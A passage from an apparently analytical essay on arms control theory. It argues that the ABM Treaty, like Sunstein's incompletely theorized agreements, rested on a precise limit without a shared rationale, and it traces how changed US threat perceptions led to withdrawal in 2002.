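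The experts' own theory was also less unified than the term "shared model" suggests. Adler describes the arms control community as several factions with common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that no consensus exists on what arms control is for, so successful treaties have served several purposes at once. People who blame wars on powerful interest groups tend to favour disarmament. Those who blame the weapons themselves want a stable balance, and those who blame particular hostile states want an advantage over those states. The ABM Treaty appealed to all three groups over its lifetime.

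The treaty therefore looks much like one of Sunstein's agreements, with a precise limit on interceptors but no settled theory behind it. Like those agreements, it was vulnerable to a change in either side's reasons for accepting it. By 2001, American leaders were more worried about a few missiles from a smaller state than about an arms race with Russia, so they no longer had their old reason to accept the limit. The United States withdrew in June 2002.
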